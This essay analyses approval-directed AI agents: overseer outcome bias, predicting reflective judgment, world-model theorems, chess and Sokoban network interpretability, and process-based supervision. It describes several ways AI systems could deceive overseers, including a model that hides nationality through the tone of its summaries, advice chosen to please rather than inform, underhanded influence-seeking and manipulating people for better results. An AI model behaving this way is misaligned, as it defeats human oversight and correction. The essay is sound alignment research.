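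An agent can still choose well when its overseer rewards luck. If the overseer's hindsight ratings are 10 and −100, a lucky deletion earns an undeserved 10, but the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent still avoids deletion. Rewarding luck leads to a worse choice when the rating scale is too narrow to reflect the full loss. On a scale from −10 to 10, the overseer can rate a disaster no lower than −10, so the expected rating for deletion becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the agent deletes the backups. An overseer who knew about the 10 percent risk and rated the action in advance could weigh the full loss of 100, and would report −1 on the same scale.

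Predictors also learn slowly from hindsight ratings when disasters are rare. If each of ten deletions carries a 10 percent risk, the chance that none goes wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A predictor trained on a run without failures would learn that deletion always earns a rating of 10. One careful rating made in advance would have been more informative than the ten hindsight ratings combined.

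But judges shouldn't ignore outcomes entirely. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. They think outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a reason to deceive their judges about that knowledge. The shopping customers were in this position, and the overseer of a very capable agent could be too.

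Lewis and Simmons (2020) describe outcome bias as pervasive and suggest that people may also show a version of it before they know the outcome. They found that people were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high. If they are right about the cause, asking for a rating in advance reduces the influence of luck but may not remove every distortion from thinking about results.

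### What longer thought adds

Reflective approval seems to avoid both problems. The overseer has time to notice the audit but doesn't know how things turned out, so luck can't influence the rating. However, it is hard to get enough examples. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans considers an approval-directed agent whose overseer would think for, say, five days. That thinking might involve mathematics, scientific experiments and moral deliberation, so predicting its results in general would require something like the full range of human reasoning. Each example also takes a long time to collect. Evans proposed using plentiful quick judgments to help predict the scarce slow ones.

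To study this, Evans and his collaborators asked people the same questions under several time limits. Some questions called for estimation, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. Others asked whether a political statement was true, and people could search the web for evidence. On the estimation questions, accuracy rose from 59 percent with a limit of 5 seconds to 79 percent with a limit of 320 seconds. On the political statements, it rose only from 56 percent at 20 seconds to 65 percent at 540 seconds. Guessing would have scored a little over 50 percent on either task.

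People also became more confident as they spent longer on a question. On the political statements, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy justified, and their answers tended to score worse on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Nine minutes is much shorter than five days, so this isn't strong evidence about careful reflection. But it suggests that a designer can't assume more thinking time will make the overseer's forecast more accurate. A predictor of reflective approval would have to reproduce any errors the overseer still made after reflecting.

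Christiano gave a more demanding definition of reflection in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person gets a few days to answer a question and can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also consult an imaginary oracle that instantly gives their considered judgment on any other question. That judgment is what they would conclude after spending a few days on that question with the same oracle.

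Someone deciding whether to delete the backups could ask the oracle who uses old files, what those people will be doing over the next few months, and which considerations are easy to overlook. Each answer would reflect days of work. But the oracle can't supply facts that the person has no way to gather. In Christiano's example, the person will get the exact weight of Mars wrong unless they have the necessary information or can collect it within those few days. He considered a definition that included the results of all possible experiments, but saw little use in it, since the machine would still have to run an experiment before acting on the result. Using considered judgment, the person can therefore recommend asking the accountant about the backups, but they can know what the accountant later needed only in hindsight.

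Christiano suggested replacing the oracle with a powerful prediction program that would answer most questions by predicting what the person would say. About 1 percent of the time, the person would work out the answer properly and the program would learn from it. Those questions have to resemble the ones people really ask. If they were random strings of characters, almost all would be gibberish, and a program could get 99.999 percent of them right while failing on every question that made sense.

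### When the agent helps its overseer think

In late 2014, Christiano proposed that Arthur could help Hugh deliberate. Arthur would predict how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur stopped and asked him instead of taking it. Hugh could ask Arthur questions before answering.

In the disk example, Hugh would start with his estimate of 2 percent and ask Arthur how likely somebody is to need the backups. Arthur would answer 10 percent and mention the audit, and Hugh would rate deletion −1 instead of 7.8. To predict that rating, Arthur has to work out what he would tell Hugh, which means making the forecast himself. Hugh still decides how bad it would be to lose files that somebody needs, but the probability in his rating now comes from Arthur.

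This brings back the problem with the shopping assistant, since Arthur's answer to Hugh is also an action that he chooses for approval. If Hugh would prefer to hear 2 percent and would never check, Arthur has no reason under the approval-directed rule to say 10 percent. Christiano answered that Hugh would oversee Arthur's advice too, again with Arthur's help. Hugh could ask what the 10 percent is based on, and Arthur could direct him to the calendar, which Hugh can read without trusting anybody.

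The method looks strongest when the questions get easier at each stage and end with something Hugh can check. Some good forecasts don't break down this way. Arthur might have learned from thousands of other servers that a certain pattern of file use usually precedes a request for old backups, but be unable to give a reason Hugh could verify. Hugh could then check Arthur's record to see whether events Arthur had called 10 percent likely happened about one time in ten. This check uses hindsight to judge the forecasts across many cases, so a single lucky deletion would count for little.

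A chain of assisted judgments could also settle on a bad answer. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to repeat it in response to whatever question they are considering. Further reflection wouldn't correct it, because each round would produce the same answer. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting anything, and he hoped that very detailed scrutiny would catch milder cases.

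Christiano expected the arrangement to develop in stages. At first Arthur has little training data and isn't much use as an assistant, so Hugh does most of the forecasting. Hugh can oversee an agent slightly smarter than he is by thinking for a long time, and that agent can then help him oversee a better one. As Arthur improves, Hugh has reason to consult him about more of an action's likely consequences, and the ratings Arthur must predict depend more on Arthur's own forecasts.

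## Can a system predict approval without modeling outcomes?

A system can predict an overseer's rating without forecasting an action's outcome, even if the overseer's rating depends on such a forecast. It might reuse what the overseer said last time, or learn which features of a situation usually go with a high rating. One way to test for this is to check whether its predictions stay accurate when something new changes the overseer's expectations.

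### Four kinds of predictor

Suppose the server's disk fills up again, and a colleague plans to restore some files from a backup tomorrow. The colleague may use the old backups or last night's copy, so the overseer estimates a 50 percent chance that somebody will need the old ones. Deletion is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, while compressing the logs is still worth 6 and asking first is worth 4. The predictor's training data contains no planned restores.

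The simplest predictor is a lookup table of past ratings. If the table is indexed by command alone, it returns the usual 7.8 for deleting old backups, and the agent deletes them. If it is indexed by command and situation, it has no entry for this case, so it can't predict a rating.

A learned shortcut links features of the situation directly to a rating. A shortcut that links only "old backups" to 7.8 makes the same error as the table. A better one may also link deletions before an audit to −1. If the calendar entry for the restore looks enough like one for an audit, this shortcut predicts −1 for deleting the backups. That is 44 points too high but still below 6, so the agent correctly compresses the logs. The same error could do harm if the only alternative to deleting the backups were shutting the server down for the night, which the overseer would rate −20. The agent would then delete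 the backups.

A partial model represents only the parts of the future that affect the rating, which here are how likely somebody is to need the backups and how much losing them would matter. It can infer that a restore reads from a backup and that nobody can read a deleted one, so it predicts −45 even though it has no past ratings of deletions before a restore. It doesn't need to represent which colleague wants the files or what is in them.

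A full simulation runs through the coming days in detail many times and averages the ratings the overseer would give the results. In 100 runs, somebody would need the backups in about 50, so the average would be near −45. Chance could easily move that average by 5 or 10 points, so the simulation may take far more computation than the partial model and still be less precise.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a hindsight method on shopping assistants. A large language model explicitly simulated what happened after a customer acted on the assistant's advice, but even this simulation covered only one purchase and its result. In practice, anyone who builds a simulator has to decide what to leave out, and the obvious things to leave out are those that wouldn't change the rating.

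The line between a shortcut and a partial model is also blurry. A shortcut that responded correctly to audits, restores, corrupted records and everything else that makes people want old files would predict ratings as well as a partial model does. Their predictions would differ only when a cue appeared that was absent from training. The theorems and experiments below are relevant to how often shortcuts are enough and whether training tends to produce something better.

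### What the world-model theorems require

Several recent theorems show that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. Richens and Everitt published one in 2024, and Richens and several colleagues published another in 2025 in *General agents need world models*. Cifuentes (2026) restates and extends the 2025 theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

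The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the current state in full and doesn't choose at random. It receives a goal, which is a sequence of things to bring about or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal of depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

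Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Somebody who can only give the agent goals and watch what it chooses can then estimate *P* with an error of at most:

> √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 22 percentage points at depth 11, 7 points at depth 101 and 2 points at depth 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals therefore has to reflect the environment more precisely.

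In the proof, the agent bets on the outcomes of its own actions. Suppose rebooting a faulty server fixes it 30 percent of the time. The agent has to press a left or right button and then reboot the server ten times. If it pressed left, it succeeds when at most *k* of the reboots work, and if it pressed right, it succeeds when more than *k* work. When *k* is 2, right is the better choice, with a 62 percent chance of success. When *k* is 3, left is better, with a 65 percent chance. A capable agent therefore switches from right to left when *k* reaches 3, and 3 out of 10 is 30 percent. An observer can learn the probability from the button presses alone, so something in the agent must have tracked it.

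Cifuentes shows that the result still holds if the agent chooses partly at random or can't see the whole state, although the estimates get somewhat worse. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the earlier theorems' requirement of a guarantee for every goal and assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests.

The theorems guarantee much less for myopic agents. At depth 1, the formula's denominator is zero, so it puts no limit on the error. Nayebi says that an agent with purely myopic goals doesn't need an accurate world model, since a trivial rule, such as always taking the same action, can be enough.

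The exemption for myopic agents doesn't show that predicting approval is easy. A depth-1 goal in the theorems concerns only what happens immediately. An approval-directed agent is myopic only about its own score, and the rating it predicts may depend on what the overseer expects to happen next month.

Another of Nayebi's results fits ratings better. In it, the agent has to say whether an event would follow a series of actions. Its answer takes a single step and doesn't affect the world, but the event can be many steps away. Suppose two histories end with the same "disk full" warning. In one, a colleague arranged a restore last week, and the chance that somebody will need the backups is 90 percent. In the other, the chance is 10 percent. An agent that tells the histories apart will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with half the time on average for an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish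 them. This is much the same argument as the earlier one about a predictor that has to give a single estimate for two different ratings.

Nayebi points out that the result applies only to distinctions the tests cover. If the tests never include a restore, an agent can score perfectly without modeling restores.

Applying these theorems to approval takes two more steps. One is to replace success at a goal with accuracy about a rating. This is fairly easy, because a numerical rating can reveal a forecast more directly than a choice does. Anyone who knows the overseer's scale can turn the −45 back into a probability, (10 + 45) / 110 = 50 percent. The forecast is hard to recover if the scale is unknown, because a rating of 8.5 could come from a 10 percent chance of needing backups that also exist elsewhere, as in the example of the second copy, or from about a 1.4 percent chance of needing backups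 that have no other copy.

In the theorems, success depends on what really happens, but a perfect predictor of immediate approval would reveal only the overseer's estimate of what will happen, right or wrong. Cifuentes notes that the theorem still holds for agents that can't see the whole state, because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. Likewise, a predictor trained on an overseer who never learns what happened has to model the world only to the extent that the overseer's expectations match it.

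So the theorems support a modest version of the objection. They require a predictor that is accurate across varied tests to distinguish any situations the overseer would rate differently, but they don't require it to represent anything else.

### Keeping only what affects the rating

In reinforcement learning, a model that leaves out everything irrelevant to value is called value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues introduced the principle of value equivalence in 2020, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains and tests it. The designer chooses a set of policies and a set of functions that estimate how good each state is. For each pair of a policy and a function, the total is the reward expected over the next few steps plus the estimated value of the state the agent ends up in. A model is value-equivalent if its totals match the real environment's for every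 pair in the chosen sets, even if it is wrong about everything else.

For example, one model of the server might correctly show that the accounts department asked for tomorrow's restore, while another shows that the sales department did. If both give a 50 percent chance that somebody will need the old backups and count losing them as equally bad, both produce a rating of −45. The second model's mistake doesn't matter for choosing what to do about the full disk.

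How much a model can leave out depends on the range of policies it has to evaluate. A model that only has to evaluate the agent's usual behavior can be very crude, but one that has to be right about every possible policy needs much more detail. Similarly, an approval predictor needs less detail if it only has to be accurate about the actions the agent usually considers than if it has to be accurate about any action the agent might think of.

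MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, is an intermediate case. It plans with a learned model that its designers train to predict rewards, values and the moves MuZero's own search will select, rather than the next screen or board position. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the learned models predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies actually earned.

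The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate a policy, and they became less accurate as the policy moved further from the behavior that produced their training data. MuZero still performs well because its search favors moves to which its policy gives high probability, and the model is more accurate about those moves.

An approval-directed agent that searches freely for the highest predicted rating has no such protection from the errors Ryan Carey warned about. A designer could make the agent favor familiar actions, as MuZero does, but then it would miss some unusual actions that the overseer would have liked.

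### Predicting a chess engine's judgment

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues in effect ran a large test of an approval predictor, with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, as the overseer. Stockfish evaluates a move by searching through the positions that could follow. The researchers had it score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They trained a neural network to predict these scores from the position and the move. The network played by choosing the move with the highest predicted score.

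*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that networks that play this way, without searching, have reached grandmaster level. So a predictor can reproduce a far-sighted overseer's ratings well enough to play excellent chess without stepping through future moves. This is strong evidence that predicting approval doesn't require a full simulation, at least in a game with fixed rules and hundreds of millions of training positions.

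Mészáros and colleagues trained a similar network, with about 270 million adjustable parameters, to see how it performed on unfamiliar positions. It learned only the engine's best move in each position, whereas the original network learned a score for every move. They removed from the training data any position that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones. The table gives the results as percentages.

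| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Familiar positions from games | 100 | 56.3 |
| Positions from games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Invented boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

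The network followed the rules nearly everywhere, but the quality of its moves held up much less well. Some of the decline is misleading, because a starting position usually offers several good moves, and Stockfish's first choice is only one of them. On the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8 percent of the time, although these positions have only about 20 legal moves. The decline on the crowded boards is harder to explain this way, because the network's move was in the top ten only 13.8 percent of the time.

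The network's performance declined similarly in whole games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth when the starting positions were shuffled. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Its opponents in Horde were weakened versions of a related engine that supports the variant. Horde changes both the position and what counts as winning, so switching to it resembles a change in an overseer's priorities.

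This network was far weaker than a grandmaster, with a rating of about 1550 on the chess site Lichess, so a stronger one might adapt better. But the pattern matches the backup example. The fact that nobody can restore a deleted file is like a rule of the game. A predictor can learn it and still misjudge how much the deletion matters in a situation unlike any it has seen.

### Look-ahead inside the network

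A chess program that plays without search may still look ahead inside its network. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues tested for this in Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. Leela normally uses its network to guide a search, and the network learns to predict which moves that search will favor. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and looked for traces of future moves in the network's internal activity.

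*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes three tests from that study. All used chess puzzles with a single winning line of three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

In one test, the researchers changed the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on whether the network chose the correct first move. In another, they cut a single connection that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's, which also made the network much less likely to choose the correct move. Last, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's activity. When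 Sandmann and colleagues repeated this test, the probe identified the third move in up to 90 percent of the puzzles that Leela solves.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of the fifth and seventh moves as well, although those of the seventh were much fainter. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares that one line depended on often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had been evaluating both.

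The network learned to look ahead, though nobody had designed it to, because it was trained to predict the results of a process that looks ahead. This is the best evidence so far that training on a far-sighted overseer's judgments can produce at least a partial outcome model.

But Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its final move. They checked which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead still worked in those puzzles, where the probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy. The late layers had shifted toward safer moves, while the solutions usually involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats,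 the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

They also ran Leela's own search on the same puzzles to see what the network should have predicted. On average, the search devoted 93.1 percent of its effort to the winning move. The network therefore had the right forecast but still mispredicted the search's judgment, which it had been trained to match. Similarly, an approval predictor might represent tomorrow's restore and still return a rating close to 7.8, because overseers have nearly always approved of deleting old backups. A wrong rating doesn't prove that the predictor lacks an outcome model, since it may have one that its ratings don't follow.

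A network can also learn to plan without a far-sighted judge to copy. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bush and colleagues used probes to find a plan inside the network that influenced its moves. The plan seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

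Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process through the network's components. They identified 59 channels, each a grid of values covering the board, that stored the intended paths of the boxes and the player. When they wiped what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Some of the network's connections also shift activity to the square where a move would lead, while walls cancel that activity. Taufeeque and colleagues call these connections part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state.

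Both networks learned games with simple rules, where success depends heavily on looking a few moves ahead. Training on office tasks might reward look-ahead less, because cues such as the wording of a command would predict most ratings with little computation.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A network can also predict outcomes very accurately without learning why they happen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

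The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's laws to predict the orbits. The researchers also looked for a formula that described the network's predicted forces in five different samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and most didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

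Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. In the simulation the planets don't pull on one another, so each orbit follows a regular shape, and a good description of the shapes is enough to predict the planets' positions.

Their experiments with the board game Othello show something closer to value equivalence. Networks trained on lists of moves learned to continue the games, and about 90 percent or more of their top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the whole board, it often misplaced some pieces, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept what it needed of the board for its original task and lost some of the rest.

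The orbit network failed when the researchers asked it about forces instead of positions, but it still predicted positions well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. An approval predictor doesn't face such a switch, because it always predicts how the overseer would rate an action. The planned restore is a harder test than a new solar system, because it introduces a new reason for wanting the backups, but an easier one than the switch to forces. The orbit experiment therefore shows that high accuracy in familiar conditions is poor evidence of an outcome model, but it doesn't show that a shortcut would fail on the restore.

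The result also doesn't contradict the findings about Leela. Vafa and colleagues tested what their networks did after further training, whereas a probe tests what information a network contains. A network can contain information about the board without using it when it learns something new.

### Judges that reason in writing

Some language models write out their reasoning before they score an answer, which seems to make it easier to check whether they forecast outcomes, but the reasoning needn't contain a forecast. A judge of the server agent might write that a colleague needs a backup tomorrow, so deleting the old ones is risky. It could also write just as much about whether the command is correct, whether it follows company policy, and whether the agent explained itself clearly, without mentioning what might happen tomorrow.

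Even when the judge forecasts the outcome, its score may not depend on that forecast. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier research on language models in which the correct answer was readable in the middle layers, but the late layers replaced it with one that agreed with the user. A better test is to change only what will happen. If the judge's notes and score both change when the restore moves from tomorrow to last week, the forecast probably affects the score, but if only the notes change, it probably doesn't.

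Some recent designs for AI agents separate the forecast from the judgment, which makes the forecast's contribution easier to measure. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a judge that compares two actions an agent could take on a website. In one version, the judge receives only the current page and the two actions. In others, it also receives a description of the predicted state after each action. The judge's training is the same in every version, so any difference in accuracy comes from the forecasts.

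*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent that uses forecasts to choose among four possible actions. A world model predicts what the agent would observe after each action, and a critic estimates the chance of eventually completing the task from there. The agent earns a reward only if it finishes within 40 steps, so the critic has to account for everything after the first step.

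That division of labor wouldn't be enough to protect the backups. After deletion, the predicted observation is a server with plenty of free space, which looks like success. To give it a low score, the critic has to account for a restore due tomorrow that may need the old backups. Predicting one step ahead therefore leaves the important part of the forecast to the critic, which could be a partial model or just another shortcut.

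*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) leaves out the description of the next state. Its judge predicts a program's reward before the program runs, and it learns from the results of programs that have already run. The equivalent for an approval-directed agent would be a predictor trained on hindsight ratings. Its training data would have to include some deletions that went wrong before it could predict the −45.

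## Can an overseer judge actions on grounds other than their outcomes?

The argument that a predictor may need to forecast outcomes assumes that overseers rate actions largely by the consequences they expect. People can also judge an action by whether it follows a rule, what type of act it is, how well the agent reasoned, or whether they would have done the same thing. If an overseer rates actions only on grounds like these, the ratings can stay the same when the expected consequences change, so a predictor can ignore those consequences without losing accuracy.

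Suppose the overseer of the server forbids deleting backups without written permission from the accounts department. To predict how this overseer will rate a deletion, the agent has to find out whether the permission exists, which is a fact about the present. The rating doesn't depend on whether the chance of somebody needing the backups is 2 percent or 10 percent.

The other grounds are harder to separate from outcomes. An overseer who objects to killing has to decide whether a proposed action counts as killing, and giving somebody a drug counts only if they die of it. An overseer who cares about the agent's reasoning might check whether it looked up when anybody last opened the files, but this matters mainly because it helps predict whether anybody will want them again. An overseer who approves of whatever they would do themselves may base that choice on its consequences. If they would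 compress the logs because of the audit, an agent that predicts their choice still has to connect audits with old files.

Overseers can also combine a rule with a forecast. Suppose deletion without permission loses 20 points, so that its rating is 10 − 110*p* − 20, where *p* is still the overseer's estimate of the chance that somebody will need the backups. The rating is −12.2 when *p* is 2 percent and −21 when it is 10 percent. Compressing the logs is rated 6, which is higher in both cases, so an agent that knew the rule and nothing about the audit would choose correctly. Once the accounts department gives permission, the ratings for deletion return to 7.8 and −1. The choice then depends on the forecast again, because 6 falls between them.

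### Judging the act itself

Moral psychologists have good evidence that people judge some acts by more than their results. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five workers toward one, but only a small minority would push a man in front of it to save the five. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases. Experiments have traced the difference partly to the use of bodily force, and partly to whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect.

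In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) explains such judgments with two processes. One attaches value directly to an action, such as hitting somebody. The other attaches value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and rates an action by its likely outcomes. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) draws a similar distinction.

Some of Cushman's evidence comes from acts that hurt nobody. In a 2012 experiment he ran with three colleagues, participants did things like shoot a person with a fake gun or hit a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion, more than when they watched somebody else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. The participants expected no injury. If they had been imagining one, watching should have affected them just as much.

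Overseers watch an agent act, however, and the people who watched showed no more aversion than those who made harmless movements. In a later series of studies, participants judged other people's actions, as an overseer would, in dilemmas like the trolley problem. They also said how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, or about seeing a football player break his leg. Those who disliked the thought of performing a harmful-looking act were much more likely to condemn others for sacrificing one person to save several, even when two years separated the two sets of questions. Dislike of harmful outcomes predicted these judgments weakly at best.

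Cushman adds that many people still condemn consensual incest between siblings after accepting that it harmed nobody. Most people also think poisoning somebody is worse than withholding an antidote, although the victim dies either way. Outcomes still matter in his account, since the participants presumably pulled the trigger only because the gun was fake. The same person can therefore use both processes.

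Step 1 of the argument is therefore true for only some judgments. But these experiments mostly use acts that people feel strongly about, and few people feel strongly about deleting a file. An overseer judging ordinary office work would probably ignore outcomes only if they chose to.

### Process-based approval

Designers can ask overseers to judge a step by how the agent did it instead of by its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, made a general case for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They define a process-based system as one that breaks a task into parts people can understand and has people supervise the reasoning directly, whereas an outcome-based system learns whatever produces good final results.

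They compare the process-based approach to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers had no record of similar telescopes unfolding successfully in space, but they understood the plan and the modules. In another example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements searches for studies and asks whether each one was a randomized trial, whether its participants were similar to them, and how high the risk of bias is. An overseer can check those answers without learning whether the supplements helped.

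Judging actions on grounds other than their outcomes can work where outcomes arrive too late, as with the effects of a policy over several decades. Also, an agent can't gain by gaming a measure of outcomes if nobody uses one.

Process-based approval can still involve forecasts. *The spectrum* (2022), the version of the essay on Ought's website, describes an outcome-based business adviser that learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser instead imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a supervisor assisted by AI tools. But the supervisor can hardly evaluate a product launch without considering whether anybody will buy the product, so the approval still depends on an expected result, even though it ignores the observed one.

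Leaving out the observed result can greatly change what an agent learns, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the decisions. When a second model judged the rewriting itself and training rewarded each step separately, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

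The researchers then scored each summary by how good a decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions came to depend on these hints. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on its outcome.

### Byrnes's criticism

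Steven Byrnes examined a version of process-based supervision from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In this version, an AI thinks for a while without access to the internet or to people, then proposes a step. Auditors occasionally stop it there, judge how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone carries it out, and use their verdict to train the AI. The training affects only the AI's thinking since its previous step.

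Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, recalls that the name at first struck him as "almost a shell game". Auditors see a list of sensible steps and call it the process, but each step is the outcome of thinking they can't see. Karnofsky's version would let an AI think for five hours in a way nobody could follow before proposing to send an email. Byrnes notes that this complaint may apply less to Ought's version, because it aims to limit a system's hidden computation.

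After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes accepted that the method solves a narrower problem. An AI that learns from results might gain a little influence by underhanded means, do better at its task because of it, and be reinforced by people who didn't notice. Karnofsky's version never rewards an AI for what happens after a proposal, so it can't reinforce this behavior. The AI would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky argued that this isn't the kind of habit that leads an AI to escape control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

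But Byrnes expects the AI to forecast, because an auditor's beliefs about the future are related to the actual future, so forecasts help the AI predict how an audit will go. This is step 4 of the argument, applied to an overseer who never looks at results. Byrnes thinks the AI would probably develop preferences about the future as well. Karnofsky considered trouble from such preferences noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for achieving unintended outcomes.

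Byrnes felt more strongly about the loss of capability. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but the auditor would have to distinguish it from a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing, which could take nearly as much work as repeating the project so far. Or suppose the AI proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so it can't reliably reward the AI for resolving its own confusion.

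He suspected that a capable AI under such supervision might be unable to do anything significant. He also warned that his view assumed AI that learns much as a human brain does, and might not apply to language models.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will probably reduce performance, and they don't recommend it for current systems. They give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a blunder and whose brilliance became clear only after the game. Like Arthur at chess, an agent trained on its overseer's approval would be unlikely to learn a move that the overseer didn't think was good. Farquhar and colleagues think such an agent could still surpass people, and do better than one that only imitates them.

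### Two ways to score a step

In mathematics, researchers can measure how well an overseer judges the process, because a step can be right or wrong wherever the solution ends up. They train process reward models, which are programs that score a solution step by step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use this name for two different things. Some models estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate the probability of eventually reaching the right answer:

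> Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps so far)

The first score evaluates the work done so far, while the second is a forecast. The paper uses the first definition, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), from the same month, uses the second.

The two scores can conflict. Suppose the question is how many 12-egg boxes you need for 100 eggs. One solution begins "100 ÷ 12 = 8.5", which is wrong, since the result is about 8.33. Another begins "100 ÷ 12 = 8, remainder 4", which is right. A language model finishes each solution eight times. From the wrong step, it rounds up to the correct answer, 9 boxes, in six attempts, but from the right step, it adds a box for the last four eggs in only five.

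| First step | Is it correct? | Attempts that reach the right answer | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ 12 = 8.5 | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 100 ÷ 12 = 8, remainder 4 | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |

An overseer who checks arithmetic prefers the second solution, while one who wants the best chance of buying the right number of boxes prefers the first. That chance also depends on which model finishes the work. A more careful model would reach 9 from either solution, so both would score 1, although the arithmetic in the first would still be wrong.

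### What happened when researchers tried both

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison on grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One language model learned by trial and error from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate solutions that people had written out. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 23.5 and 22.3 percent of problems. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8 percent of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent of the second's. The people checking the steps often disagreed, and counting only errors that both checkers found lowers the figures to 7.9 and 4.8 percent.

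In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. Training on final answers doesn't penalize a false statement like that when the answer is right.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer. Its predictions matched people's verdicts on individual steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcomes it was trained to predict only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that checking steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. So a model trained to predict outcomes had largely learned to judge the process. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other kinds of tasks, an agent might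 get better results by manipulating people.

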